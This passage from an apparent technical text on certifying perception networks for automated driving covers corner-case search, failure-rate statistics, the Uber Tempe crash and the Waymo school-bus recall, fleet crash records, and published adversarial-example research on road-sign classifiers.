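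In a simple example, two networks distinguish cars from faces, λ1 is 1, and the coverage term is left out. For a picture of a red car, network A gives "car" a probability of 0.95 and network B gives it 0.90, so the objective, A's probability minus B's, is 0.05. The program calculates how each pixel affects the objective, changes the image slightly to increase it, and repeats. When A gives 0.85 and B gives 0.40, the objective is 0.45 and B classifies the car as a face, so the program saves the image and moves on to the next one. Training uses the same calculus to change the weights instead of the image.

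*DeepXplore* restricted the changes to keep the images plausible. The program could make the whole image lighter or darker, cover one small rectangle, or add tiny black rectangles that imitate dirt on the lens. It tested 15 networks, three for each of five data sets, with 132,057 units in total. The search found thousands of inputs on which the networks disagreed, on average one per second on a laptop. In the best-known example, a driving network correctly steers left, but when the image is slightly darker, it steers right, towards a guardrail.

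That result is striking because the three driving networks scored over 99.9% on ordinary test images by the researchers' measure, one minus the mean squared steering error. Still, the networks computed steering angles for separate images and did not drive a car, so the crash into the guardrail is an inference. A real car would process the next image a fraction of a second later and might correct the error.

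Differential testing cannot find a mistake that all the networks share. The three driving networks were variants of one Nvidia design, and the researchers trained them all on the same recordings. If those recordings contain no wheelchair users, all three networks may miss them in the same way, leaving no disagreement for the test to detect. The permitted changes also never add a new object to the road, so the search mostly explores pixel-level changes.

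The coverage term was meant to keep the search from finding the same underlying error repeatedly. *DeepXplore* reports 34.4% higher neuron coverage than with the same number of randomly picked images, and *RobOT* (2021) describes two later tools, DeepHunter and ADAPT, that use finer coverage measures. But coverage is only weakly linked to faults, so higher coverage is poor evidence that thousands of failures have many different causes.

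### Changing the image but not the answer

DeepTest, which Yuchi Tian and colleagues presented in 2018, needs only one network. It takes a road image with a known steering angle and alters it by changing the brightness or contrast, blurring, shifting or rotating it, or adding artificial rain or fog. The correct angle should stay nearly the same, so a large change in the network's output counts as a failure. Engineers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. Another example is the previous section's requirement that snow must not change a pedestrian's classification.

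The rule needs a tolerance, because even a good network will not return exactly the same angle. DeepTest reports a failure if the squared error on the changed image exceeds a chosen multiple of the network's mean squared error on the original images. With a mean of 4 square degrees and a multiple of 5, the limit is 20 square degrees, so an error of 4 degrees passes and an error of 5 degrees fails. A higher multiple produces fewer false alarms but misses more real failures.

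The search found thousands of wrong outputs in three of the best networks from a public self-driving competition. As with *DeepXplore*, the count is of images rather than causes. The count also depends on the rule being right, and a large rotation or sideways shift may call for a different steering angle. In thick fog the car should slow down, which a test of the steering angle alone does not check. The method suits known disturbances, but someone has to think of each one and program it.

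### Searching in simulation

In a simulator, engineers can also vary what people and vehicles do, whereas image changes leave the sequence of events the same. For a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, they might choose ranges for the car's speed, her walking speed, the distance at which she appears, the light and the colour of her coat. Testing every combination of ten values for each of these five parameters would take 100,000 runs, and ten parameters would take ten billion.

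A search algorithm avoids running every combination. It might start with 100 random ones and record the smallest distance between car and pedestrian in each. It then slightly varies the parameters of the ten closest encounters, runs them again, and repeats the process until it finds collisions. If the search rewards only small distances, it will return mostly cases where no system could stop in time, and the engineers will learn little about the network. For example, a car braking at 8 m/s² from 50 km/h needs about 12 metres to stop even with no reaction time, so it can't stop for a pedestrian who appears 10 metres ahead.

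ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), a standard for scenario-based testing of automated driving, covers this kind of work. It has annexes on constrained random testing to find unknown critical scenarios, checking virtual test platforms, and judging whether traffic data are sufficient to set the parameter ranges. The search cannot go outside those ranges, so if engineers assume that pedestrians only cross at crossings, no run will include one who crosses elsewhere.

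Simulated images also differ from real ones. A network may fail because the simulator draws coats badly, which wastes the engineers' time. Worse, it may succeed because the simulator leaves out the glare of a low sun, which can hide a real weakness. Engineers can measure some of this gap by rebuilding recorded drives in the simulator and comparing the network's outputs on the real and simulated images. They should also repeat a sample of the dangerous scenarios on a test track with dummies.

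Generative models produce more realistic images. In 2025 Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, presented GAIA-2, a model that generates video from the viewpoints of several car cameras at once. Engineers can specify the weather, the road and the movements of other vehicles, which makes rare combinations much easier to produce. But GAIA-2 also learned from recorded driving, so it may draw an unfamiliar object wrongly or turn it into a familiar one. A person still has to judge whether the scene is plausible and what the car should have done.

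### Mining recordings from the fleet

Cars in service encounter situations that nobody would have thought to simulate. The cars cannot store and send all their data, so developers define triggers for saving a recording, such as hard braking, a driver taking over, or the radar detecting an object where the camera detects none. Some developers also run a new network silently alongside the one in control and record where the two differ. Engineers label the recordings, search the archive for similar scenes and add both to the training and test data.

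Fleet data is probably the best source of unexpected cases, but it depends on the triggers for recording an event. If every sensor misses a pedestrian who then steps back onto the kerb, the car drives on and records nothing unusual. A small fleet in a sunny city will also collect little data on snow.

Some companies and researchers publish collections of rare scenes. CODA, from 2022, contains 1,500 real road scenes with unusual objects. Standard detectors trained on large driving data sets had an average recall of at most 12.8% on these objects. In 2025 Waymo released a larger collection of 4,021 driving segments, about 12 hours in total, showing situations that it estimates occur in less than 0.03% of driving. Such collections help to compare networks, but a scene in a public test set is a known scenario. A good score on the test set is evidence about Area 2, and developers may have tuned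 their networks to that set.

### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

A detector for unfamiliar inputs scores each image by how far it departs from the training data. The simplest version uses the network's confidence, so an image whose most probable class reaches only 40% would look suspicious. Other detectors compare the network's internal activity on the new image with its activity on the training images. Still others use a second network, trained to reconstruct ordinary road images, and measure how badly it reconstructs the new one.

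Engineers then choose a threshold. If 1% of ordinary images exceed it, a camera that delivers ten images per second produces 360 false alarms an hour. That is tolerable if the detector only selects recordings for people to review later, but not if each alarm triggers a fallback while driving. A higher threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more unfamiliar objects.

Networks can also be confidently wrong about unfamiliar things, so low confidence is not a reliable way to detect them. A detector for unfamiliar inputs helps least with rare combinations and sequences, where each image may closely resemble the training data. In 2018, an automated car failed to recognise a woman walking beside a bicycle on a lit road at night, although this is not an unusual sight.

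### Tempe, Arizona, 2018

On 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h).

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
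|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

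The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Without those positions, it could not work out that she was walking across the road. It assumed either that she was standing still or that she was a vehicle or bicycle that would follow its lane.

Uber's software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it might not have predicted her path even if it had. It didn't assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict that they would cross only from their observed movement, and only if it continuously classified them as pedestrians.

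The software detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then withheld braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to avoid braking violently for false alarms. Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to intervene, but she was looking at her phone. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking to avoid radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, and a later track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle supported this finding.

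The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original impact.

It is not known whether a learned component was at fault. The wrong labels may well have come from a trained network, but the NTSB's analysis mentions machine learning only as a general part of how such systems are developed. The discarded history, the missing goal and the delayed braking were design decisions.

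Uber already knew that people crossed the road away from crossings. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators reported meeting such people regularly, and Uber used motorised dummies to train operators for it. In the terms of ISO 21448, published four years later, this was a known hazardous scenario, but the designers of the prediction software had not dealt with it. Giving them the operators' reports would have helped more than a larger search for corner cases.

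### Waymo and the school buses, 2025 and 2026

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. From September 2025, some Waymo taxis stopped and then drove on too early. Waymo explained the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already contained a feature to keep the car from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes treated the car as obstructing the bus and moved it to clear the road.

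Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October while analysing a rise in such events, and the company updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 24 November, NHTSA wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents documented by the school district in Austin, Texas (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo announced a recall on 5 December (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025) and filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the defect and of no collisions.

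The violations continued. By late January 2026 the Austin district had counted 23, as Blad reports, and the NTSB had opened an investigation. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one incident. On 12 January a Waymo car stopped correctly and sent a remote worker a query about whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Five other vehicles, apparently with human drivers, also passed the bus.

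*Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo also met the district in December to review data collection on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that recognising the signals was part of the problem, although the recall report lists only the prediction and the feature for clearing the way as causes.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the regulator's finding that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had improved the behaviour significantly and had received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet determined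 what caused the later incidents.

Here too, no public document establishes that a learned component was at fault. Waymo did not say in its recall report whether the new prediction method was a trained network, and the remote worker's wrong answer was a human error. A stopped school bus is also a common situation. The failure came from a changed prediction combined with an older feature that had a sensible purpose, and testing either part alone could easily have missed it. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so even a few hundred test encounters might have passed without a failure.

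### Judging a search

An assessor should begin by asking where the list of scenarios came from. A serious team can show which parameters it varied, why it chose their ranges and which sources it used, including crash records, complaints and reports from its own test drivers. The assessor can then pick a hazard from the drivers' training material and ask where the software and the tests deal with it. In Tempe, this check would have revealed that the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crossings.

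The number of failures found means little until the team has grouped them by cause, because a thousand darkened images may all reveal the same weakness. For each cause, the file should contain an explanation, a correction and a test on new examples.

It also helps to test the search itself. The team can train a version of the network without any images of cyclists at night and give it to colleagues who do not know what is missing. If their search misses this weakness, it is not reassuring when the same search finds none in the real network.

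Comparing the results of two independent searches gives a rough estimate of how many causes of failure remain unfound. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If one team finds 40 distinct causes, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The teams have found 50 between them, so about ten remain. The estimate assumes that the searches are independent and that all causes are equally easy to find. Neither is quite true, and teams that use the same simulator will tend to find the same problems, which makes the estimate too low.

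Finally, the assessor should check that after each software change, the team reruns its old scenarios on the complete system, including features nobody touched, and compares incident rates in service before and after the release. The team should count every car that passes a stopped school bus, whether the cause was a wrong prediction, a misread light or a remote worker's answer.

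## Estimating the failure rate from tests

A search for corner cases produces a list of failures, but safety targets are usually rates, such as one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To estimate a rate, engineers have to count failures in tests where each situation comes up as often as it does in service. A good system may well have no failures in these tests, so engineers need to know how much a test without failures proves.

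### The bound after a test without failures

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds on the next. The probability of passing n trials in a row is then (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out every p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest p that they cannot rule out solves

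(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

With no failures in n tests, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n, or 1% for 300 tests. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. One failure in n tests raises the 95% limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

People sometimes mistake the limit for an estimate of the failure rate. A system that fails on average once in n trials still has about a 37% chance of passing all n.

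| Target | Failure-free testing for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
| 10^-7 failures per hour | 30 million hours, or 3,400 years |
| 10^-9 failures per flight hour | 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |

A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years to support the aviation target. The last row comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. The target in that row is the death rate on American roads. If nobody died, a hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would cover the required distance in 12.5 years. Measuring the rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate for human drivers.

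Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument for all ultra-reliable software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also argued that redundancy doesn't avoid the problem. If one channel fails with probability 10^-4 per hour and another with 10^-5, testing can measure both probabilities, and their product is 10^-9. But multiplying them is valid only if the channels fail independently, and confirming that to the necessary precision takes as much testing as measuring the whole system.

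Aviation's software levels require evidence about how software was developed, not a measured failure rate, so they avoid the problem of estimating one from tests. Developers can provide much less of that evidence for a perception network, so the test results matter more.

### Why benchmark accuracy is not a failure rate

Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, define the figure that an assessor needs. Each input x has some probability Op(x) of turning up in service. Engineers call this distribution the operational profile. The failure probability adds up the inputs that the network gets wrong:

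failure probability = sum of Op(x) over all x with a wrong output

For a system that acts on demand, this is the probability of failure per demand that IEC 61508 uses. A benchmark error rate gives every test image the same weight, so it equals the failure probability only if the test set has the same mix of images as the road. The detector described earlier missed 0.5% of pedestrians by day and 30% at night, which came to 1.1% of all pedestrians in a test set with few night images. If 40% of pedestrians in service appear at night, the detector misses 12.3% of all pedestrians.

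A score per image also doesn't give a failure rate over time. At 30 frames a second, a camera delivers 108,000 frames an hour, so a miss probability of 10^-4 per frame gives about 11 missed frames an hour. Tracking software can bridge a single missed frame, so the dangerous misses are longer ones, for example 15 frames in a row, or half a second.

If misses were independent, the probability of a run of 15 misses starting at a given frame would be 10^-60. But successive frames show the same person in the same light and coat. If, after one miss, the network has a 90% chance of missing the person in the next frame too, the average run lasts ten frames, about one run starts per hour, and 23% of runs last at least 15 frames. The car would then fail to detect someone for half a second or more about once every four hours, even though its accuracy per frame is still 99.99%.

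A detector's failure to spot a pedestrian can be harmless, for example when the pedestrian is 80 metres away on the pavement. The relevant trial is therefore a whole encounter, which counts as a failure if the car endangers the pedestrian.

### What has to hold for the bound to apply

Treating each video frame as a trial greatly overstates the sample size. If a million frames without a miss come from 2,000 encounters, the upper limit on the failure rate is closer to 3 in 2,000 than to 3 in a million. Zhao and colleagues cite a view that dependence between successive demands has a negligible effect when failures are absent or rare, and they ask for further study. That view may be reasonable for separate encounters, but it is not reasonable for video frames.

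The sample must also represent the operational profile. A million miles of driving in Phoenix includes almost no snow, and test drivers who avoid roadworks leave them out of the sample. Even a representative sample goes out of date when the service expands to a new city or people start riding a new kind of scooter.

Rare event types create a different difficulty. The bound covers the total failure rate, however many causes contribute to it, so a long list of rare causes doesn't make it wrong. It does make the rate hard to reduce. Imagine two cars that each fail once in 10,000 miles on average:

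| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct causes of failure | 1,000 | 1 million |
| How often each cause turns up | Once in 10 million miles | Once in 10 billion miles |
| Failures seen in 10 million test miles | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of the failure rate left after fixing every cause seen | 37% | 99.9% |

Car B has a heavy tail, so its engineers can fix a thousand problems and leave the car almost as dangerous as before. They can detect this from their own records with an estimator by I. J. Good and Alan Turing. The probability that the next failure has a new cause is roughly the number of causes seen exactly once, divided by the number of failures. This probability is about 0.37 for car A and almost 1 for car B.

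Then there is retraining. A clean record belongs to the version that earned it, so strictly n goes back to zero. An inequality recovers some of the old evidence, since the new version can fail where the old one succeeded only if the two behave differently:

failure probability of new version ≤ failure probability of old version + probability that they differ

A new version's failure rate is at most the old version's failure rate plus the rate at which the two versions differ. Developers can estimate how often they differ without labels by replaying recorded drives through both. If the old version's failure rate is at most 3 in 100 million encounters but the two versions differ in one encounter in 1,000, this guarantees only that the new version fails in at most about one encounter in 1,000. Engineers must then examine the differences one by one. A replay also can't show how people would have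 reacted to a car that behaved differently.

### Giving credit for evidence from before the test

In an ordinary Bayesian analysis, the assessor assigns a probability to every possible value of p before the test and updates it afterwards. When the test shows no failures, the result depends heavily on that starting assumption, and a convenient choice can make the estimate too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues propose conservative Bayesian inference for networks, in which the assessor states only what she can defend, for example that she is 90% confident that p is at most 10^-5. The calculation then uses the least favourable distribution that fits this statement.

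Call her confidence θ, the value she trusts ε, and the requirement r, with ε below r. In the least favourable case, p equals ε with probability θ and otherwise lies just above r. After n passes, the odds that the system meets the requirement are

θ / (1 − θ) × ((1 − ε) / (1 − r))^n ≈ θ / (1 − θ) × e^(n(r − ε))

Let r be 10^-4, the limit that IEC 61508 sets at SIL 4 for functions that act on demand. With θ = 0.9, the prior odds are 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Reaching 19 to 1 takes about 8,300 passed tests, compared with 30,000 under the 3/n bound. With θ = 0.5 it takes 33,000, so weak prior evidence does not reduce the number of tests needed.

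Even with this method, testing to the aviation target is impractical. An assessor who is 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 10^-10 per hour still needs about 830 million failure-free hours, or 95,000 years, to be 95% sure that it is below 10^-9. If she is more than 95% sure before testing, she needs no tests, and the safety case depends entirely on her reasons for that confidence.

Formal proofs and thorough reviews may give grounds for believing that a conventional program has no faults. Zhao and colleagues look for similar grounds for a neural network by splitting its error into three parts. Estimation error is the gap between the trained network and the best one with the same architecture, and approximation error is the gap between that network and the best possible classifier. Good development can reduce both, but the Bayes error remains. It comes from inputs with no single right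 answer, such as a blurred shape that one labeller marks as a pedestrian and another does not. Developers can therefore rarely claim that a perception network is perfect, and there is no accepted way to turn a training record into a confidence figure such as 90%. The published theorems also assume a frozen system and a constant operational profile, the same conditions that limit the 3/n bound.

### Bounds from learning theory

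Generalisation bounds offer prior evidence of a mathematical kind. They limit the error on new data by the error on the training data plus a penalty for how many different functions the training could have produced. In the simplest version, with M possible functions and n independent examples, the following holds with 95% confidence:

true error ≤ training error + √((ln M + 3) / 2n)

ResNet-50 has 25 million weights. At 32 bits each, they allow 2 to the power of 800 million different networks, so ln M is about 555 million. With a million training images, the penalty is about 16.7, or 1,670 percentage points. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so this bound doesn't constrain it. The developers would need 2.8 trillion images to reduce the penalty to one percentage point.

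The formula allows for training having picked the worst of all those networks, one that memorised its examples. Newer bounds use the fact that training tends to find networks with a short description. Some of these bounds are below 100%, but they remain far above 10^-4. A separate test set gives a much tighter bound because the engineers choose the network before they see the test images. M is therefore 1, and a million images reduce the penalty to 0.12 percentage points. Both calculations require future inputs to come from the same distribution as the examples.

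### Making failures more frequent in simulation

In importance sampling, engineers simulate dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road, then correct for the difference. If a situation x has probability f(x) on the road and g(x) in the simulation, they weight each failure in that situation by f(x)/g(x).

Suppose that a child runs out between parked cars in one of 100,000 encounters, that the car fails in 1% of these cases, and that it never fails otherwise. Its failure probability is 10^-7, and ordinary simulation would take a billion runs to produce 100 failures. If the engineers make the child appear in half of all runs, 20,000 runs are enough to produce 100 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. The weights add up to 0.002, and dividing by 20,000 runs gives 10^-7 again, with a standard error of about 10%.

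The saving depends on knowing how often each situation really occurs and which situations make the network fail, and the simulator cannot supply either. If children run out into the road five times as often as the engineers assume, the estimate is five times too low. The estimate also omits any cause of failure that nobody put into the simulator, so it covers only known hazards.

### A proposal for statistical certificates

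*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes making such estimates the basis of approval. An authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must withstand. The developer then shows by sampling that the network stays within the limit, and repeats the sampling after every material update. The procedure doesn't require access to the network's weights.

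The sampling uses an existing method, RoMA. It takes an image the network classifies correctly, randomly alters it many times, and each time records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. If these values follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, RoMA calculates the probability that the confidence in a wrong answer crosses a set threshold. An extension, gRoMA, averages the results over many images of one category, such as pedestrians, and adds a margin of error.

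The low estimate comes mostly from assuming a normal distribution. Suppose that, over perhaps a thousand samples, the wrong answer's confidence averages 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A value of 0.5 is then eight standard deviations above the mean, and the formula gives a probability below 10^-15 of reaching it. But a thousand samples cannot show how the distribution behaves that far out. If one glare pattern in a million makes the network lose the pedestrian, the samples will almost certainly miss that pattern and still look normally distributed.

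Levy and Perl cite comparisons of RoMA's estimates with exact counts. On the small ACAS Xu networks, the estimates were within 1% of the true values. For a language model reading text with typing errors, RoMA estimated 94.44% where the true figure was 94.61%. That difference of 0.17 percentage points is small enough for many purposes, but it is over a million times larger than 10^-9, the hourly limit in their example of an emergency braking system.

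The margin of error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, so the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the margin. A margin of 10^-9 at 99% confidence takes 2.3 × 10^18 samples, or 73,000 years at a million a second. If no sample fails, 4.6 billion are enough to bound the failure rate at 10^-9 with the same confidence. But the samples are disturbed images, so this bounds the failure rate per disturbed image rather than per hour of driving.

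A more basic gap is that the procedure starts from images the network already gets right, so it doesn't count the pedestrians the network misses without any disturbance. Levy and Perl also exclude deliberate attacks and inputs unlike those in the certified range. They present the braking example as a proof of concept and leave tests on a real deployed system for later. For known disturbances such as sensor noise, the method could give an assessor a useful and repeatable figure, but that figure would not justify certifying that the network detects pedestrians.

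### The record of driverless fleets

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, while other operators release very limited figures or none. Its update announced on 24 September (Waymo, 2026) covers 271.3 million miles up to the end of June, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with police records for human drivers in the same areas, leaves out freeways, and adjusts the human rate to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also adds an estimate of unreported crashes to the human rate.

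The most recent independent analysis is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. It covers the first 50 million of these miles, from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the reports that operators of automated cars must file even for trivial contacts, and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each incident. Of 736 incidents across several companies, 159 possibly met this test, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo car.

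| Analysis and outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, police-reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| IIHS, non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Waymo, any injury | About 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.18 (0.15–0.21) |
| Waymo, serious injury or death | About 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.05 (0.01–0.15) |

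The counts and intervals in the two Waymo rows follow from Waymo's published percentages, assuming that crashes occur independently and that the human rate is exact. The two analyses share some of their miles and both rely on Waymo's own mileage, but they use different methods and agree closely on injuries. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between Waymo's crash rate and the human rate.

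There is much less data on particular kinds of crash. Teoh and colleagues found three crashes with cyclists, a ratio of 1.19 with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, which is compatible with a large improvement or a serious deterioration. They found no deaths. At the human rate for those streets, a car would be involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, so even a car no better than a human driver would have a 33% chance of being involved in none. Waymo has now driven more than five times that distance and still considers it too little for a separate result on deaths.

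Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' objection that the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers, so much of the difference may come from automatic emergency braking. Waymo points to a study with the insurer Swiss Re, which found 90% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than for recent car models. That weakens the objection about old cars but does not address distracted drivers. Empty cars also lower the injury rate, and Teoh and colleagues found nobody on board in 31 of the 64 crashes. They add that a crash rate lower than that of human drivers does not by itself make a deployment "safe".

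These figures describe a complete service, which is the bigger limitation for someone certifying a network. The results also depend on laser scanners, radar, maps, the planner, remote workers and the choice of streets. If the camera network misses a pedestrian but the laser scanner detects her, the miss does not appear in the crash record. The same network could have a very different record in a car without a laser scanner.

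Waymo also pools the miles from all its software releases, because splitting them would leave too few for each release. The total can therefore hide a release that is worse than the one before. A software change in August 2025 sent cars past stopped school buses but caused no known collisions, so it would not have shown up in the crash rate. Waymo treats the fleet record as a check after deployment and uses other evidence to decide whether to release new software.

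## Testing against adversarial inputs

Test drives and fleet records measure how often a network fails on inputs from ordinary traffic. An attacker can instead supply adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered, often only slightly, to make the network fail.

To test for such inputs, engineers first set the attacker's budget, which is the largest change the attacker may make. They choose a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a limit, usually written ε (epsilon). The maximum norm is the largest change to any single value. In an image whose colour values run from 0 to 255, a limit of 2/255 under this norm lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to two steps, which hardly anyone would notice. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it also permits a large change to a few values. A sticker can have any colours but covers only part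 of the scene, so testers limit its area instead.

An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 150,528 values. A perturbation budget of 2/255 permits five settings for each value, so the number of possible images has about 105,000 digits. Attackers cannot try them all and have to search, which is easier if they know more about the network. In a white-box attack, they know its weights. In a black-box attack, they can only observe its outputs, or they prepare the attack on a different network and hope that it also works on the target.

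### Why small changes add up

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the problem in image classifiers and introduced the term "adversarial examples". They looked for the smallest change r that makes a network f put an image x in a wrong class l of their choice:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) reports that barely visible changes to an image can make a network misclassify it. The paper describes finding such a change for every image tried, on every network. One network classified a series of altered photographs as ostriches.

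The same researchers compared these changes with random noise on handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation equal to the difference between black and white made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to 0%. Some altered images also misled other networks, even ones with a different structure or different training data. Across pairs drawn from six models, the share of images altered to mislead one model that also misled the other ranged from 2% to 87%.

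Researchers at first blamed the highly irregular functions that deep networks compute. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like a plain weighted sum:

score = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn

Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 150,528 inputs on a scale from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker may change each input by 2/255, or 0.00784. If the attacker raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers the others, each change adds 0.00784 × 0.01 = 0.0000784 to the score. Together, the changes add 0.0000784 × 150,528 = 11.8.

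Random noise of the same size raises or lowers each input with equal probability, so most of the effects cancel. The standard deviation of their total is 0.0000784 × √150,528, or about 0.03.

If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the image shows a pedestrian, a score of 4.6 means a probability of 99%. An aligned change that lowers the score brings it to −7.2 and the probability to 0.07%. Noise typically moves the probability by a few hundredths of a percentage point. A tester who tried a million noisy versions of the image would probably never see the score shift by more than about 0.15.

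Engineers often test the robustness of conventional software by adding random noise to its inputs. This test can entirely miss a camera network's vulnerability to adversarial inputs, because the aligned change is √n times as strong as the noise. That factor is 388 here and about 2,500 for a 1920 by 1080 image. It is only 2.2 for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, so random tests are much more informative for small control networks.

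The weights of a real network do not act on the score separately, so the attacker calculates how each input affects the error J, as the *DeepXplore* search does for its objective. The "fast gradient sign method" of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every input by ε in whichever direction increases the error:

altered image = x + ε · sign(slope of J with respect to x)

This one step raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% for a simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The allowed change to each pixel was large, at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but people can still read such digits easily.

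The weighted sum is a simplification. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how often a network switches from one linear formula to another along a path through its inputs. The networks switched more often in the adversarial direction than in a random one, which contradicts the claim that they behave linearly in the adversarial direction. The weighted sum shows how tiny changes can add up, but it doesn't fully explain why real networks fail. Szegedy and colleagues measured the weakness of noise tests directly, so that finding does not depend on the explanation.

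### Altered road signs and commercial cars

Changing every pixel requires access to the image inside the car, and an intruder with that access could probably do more damage in other ways. From outside, an attacker can only change what is in front of the camera. The change has to work at different distances, at different angles and in different light, and it has to use colours that a printer can produce.

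Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers that resembled graffiti on a real stop sign. Their classifier mistook it for a different sign in every image from the stationary tests and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. However, the researchers had built the classifier and knew its weights. They also gave it images already cropped to the sign, whereas a car must first find the sign in the whole scene.

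Other researchers objected on this point the same year in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes several such exchanges, in which one group reported a physical attack and another found that it failed under more realistic conditions. Eykholt and colleagues later extended their method to a detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, with signs that consistently misled a car in real driving. For attacks on lane detection, *Beyond the Glow* reports failure rates from about 33% to 100% when luminescent markers alter the lane lines. Physical tests on a device running Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, supported the digital results.

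The broadest test on commercial cars suggests that most of these attacks do not work on them. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They reproduced three published attacks that make a sign undetectable, preparing each on two public networks. The cars had five sign-recognition functions between them, two for stop signs and three for speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack, network and function.

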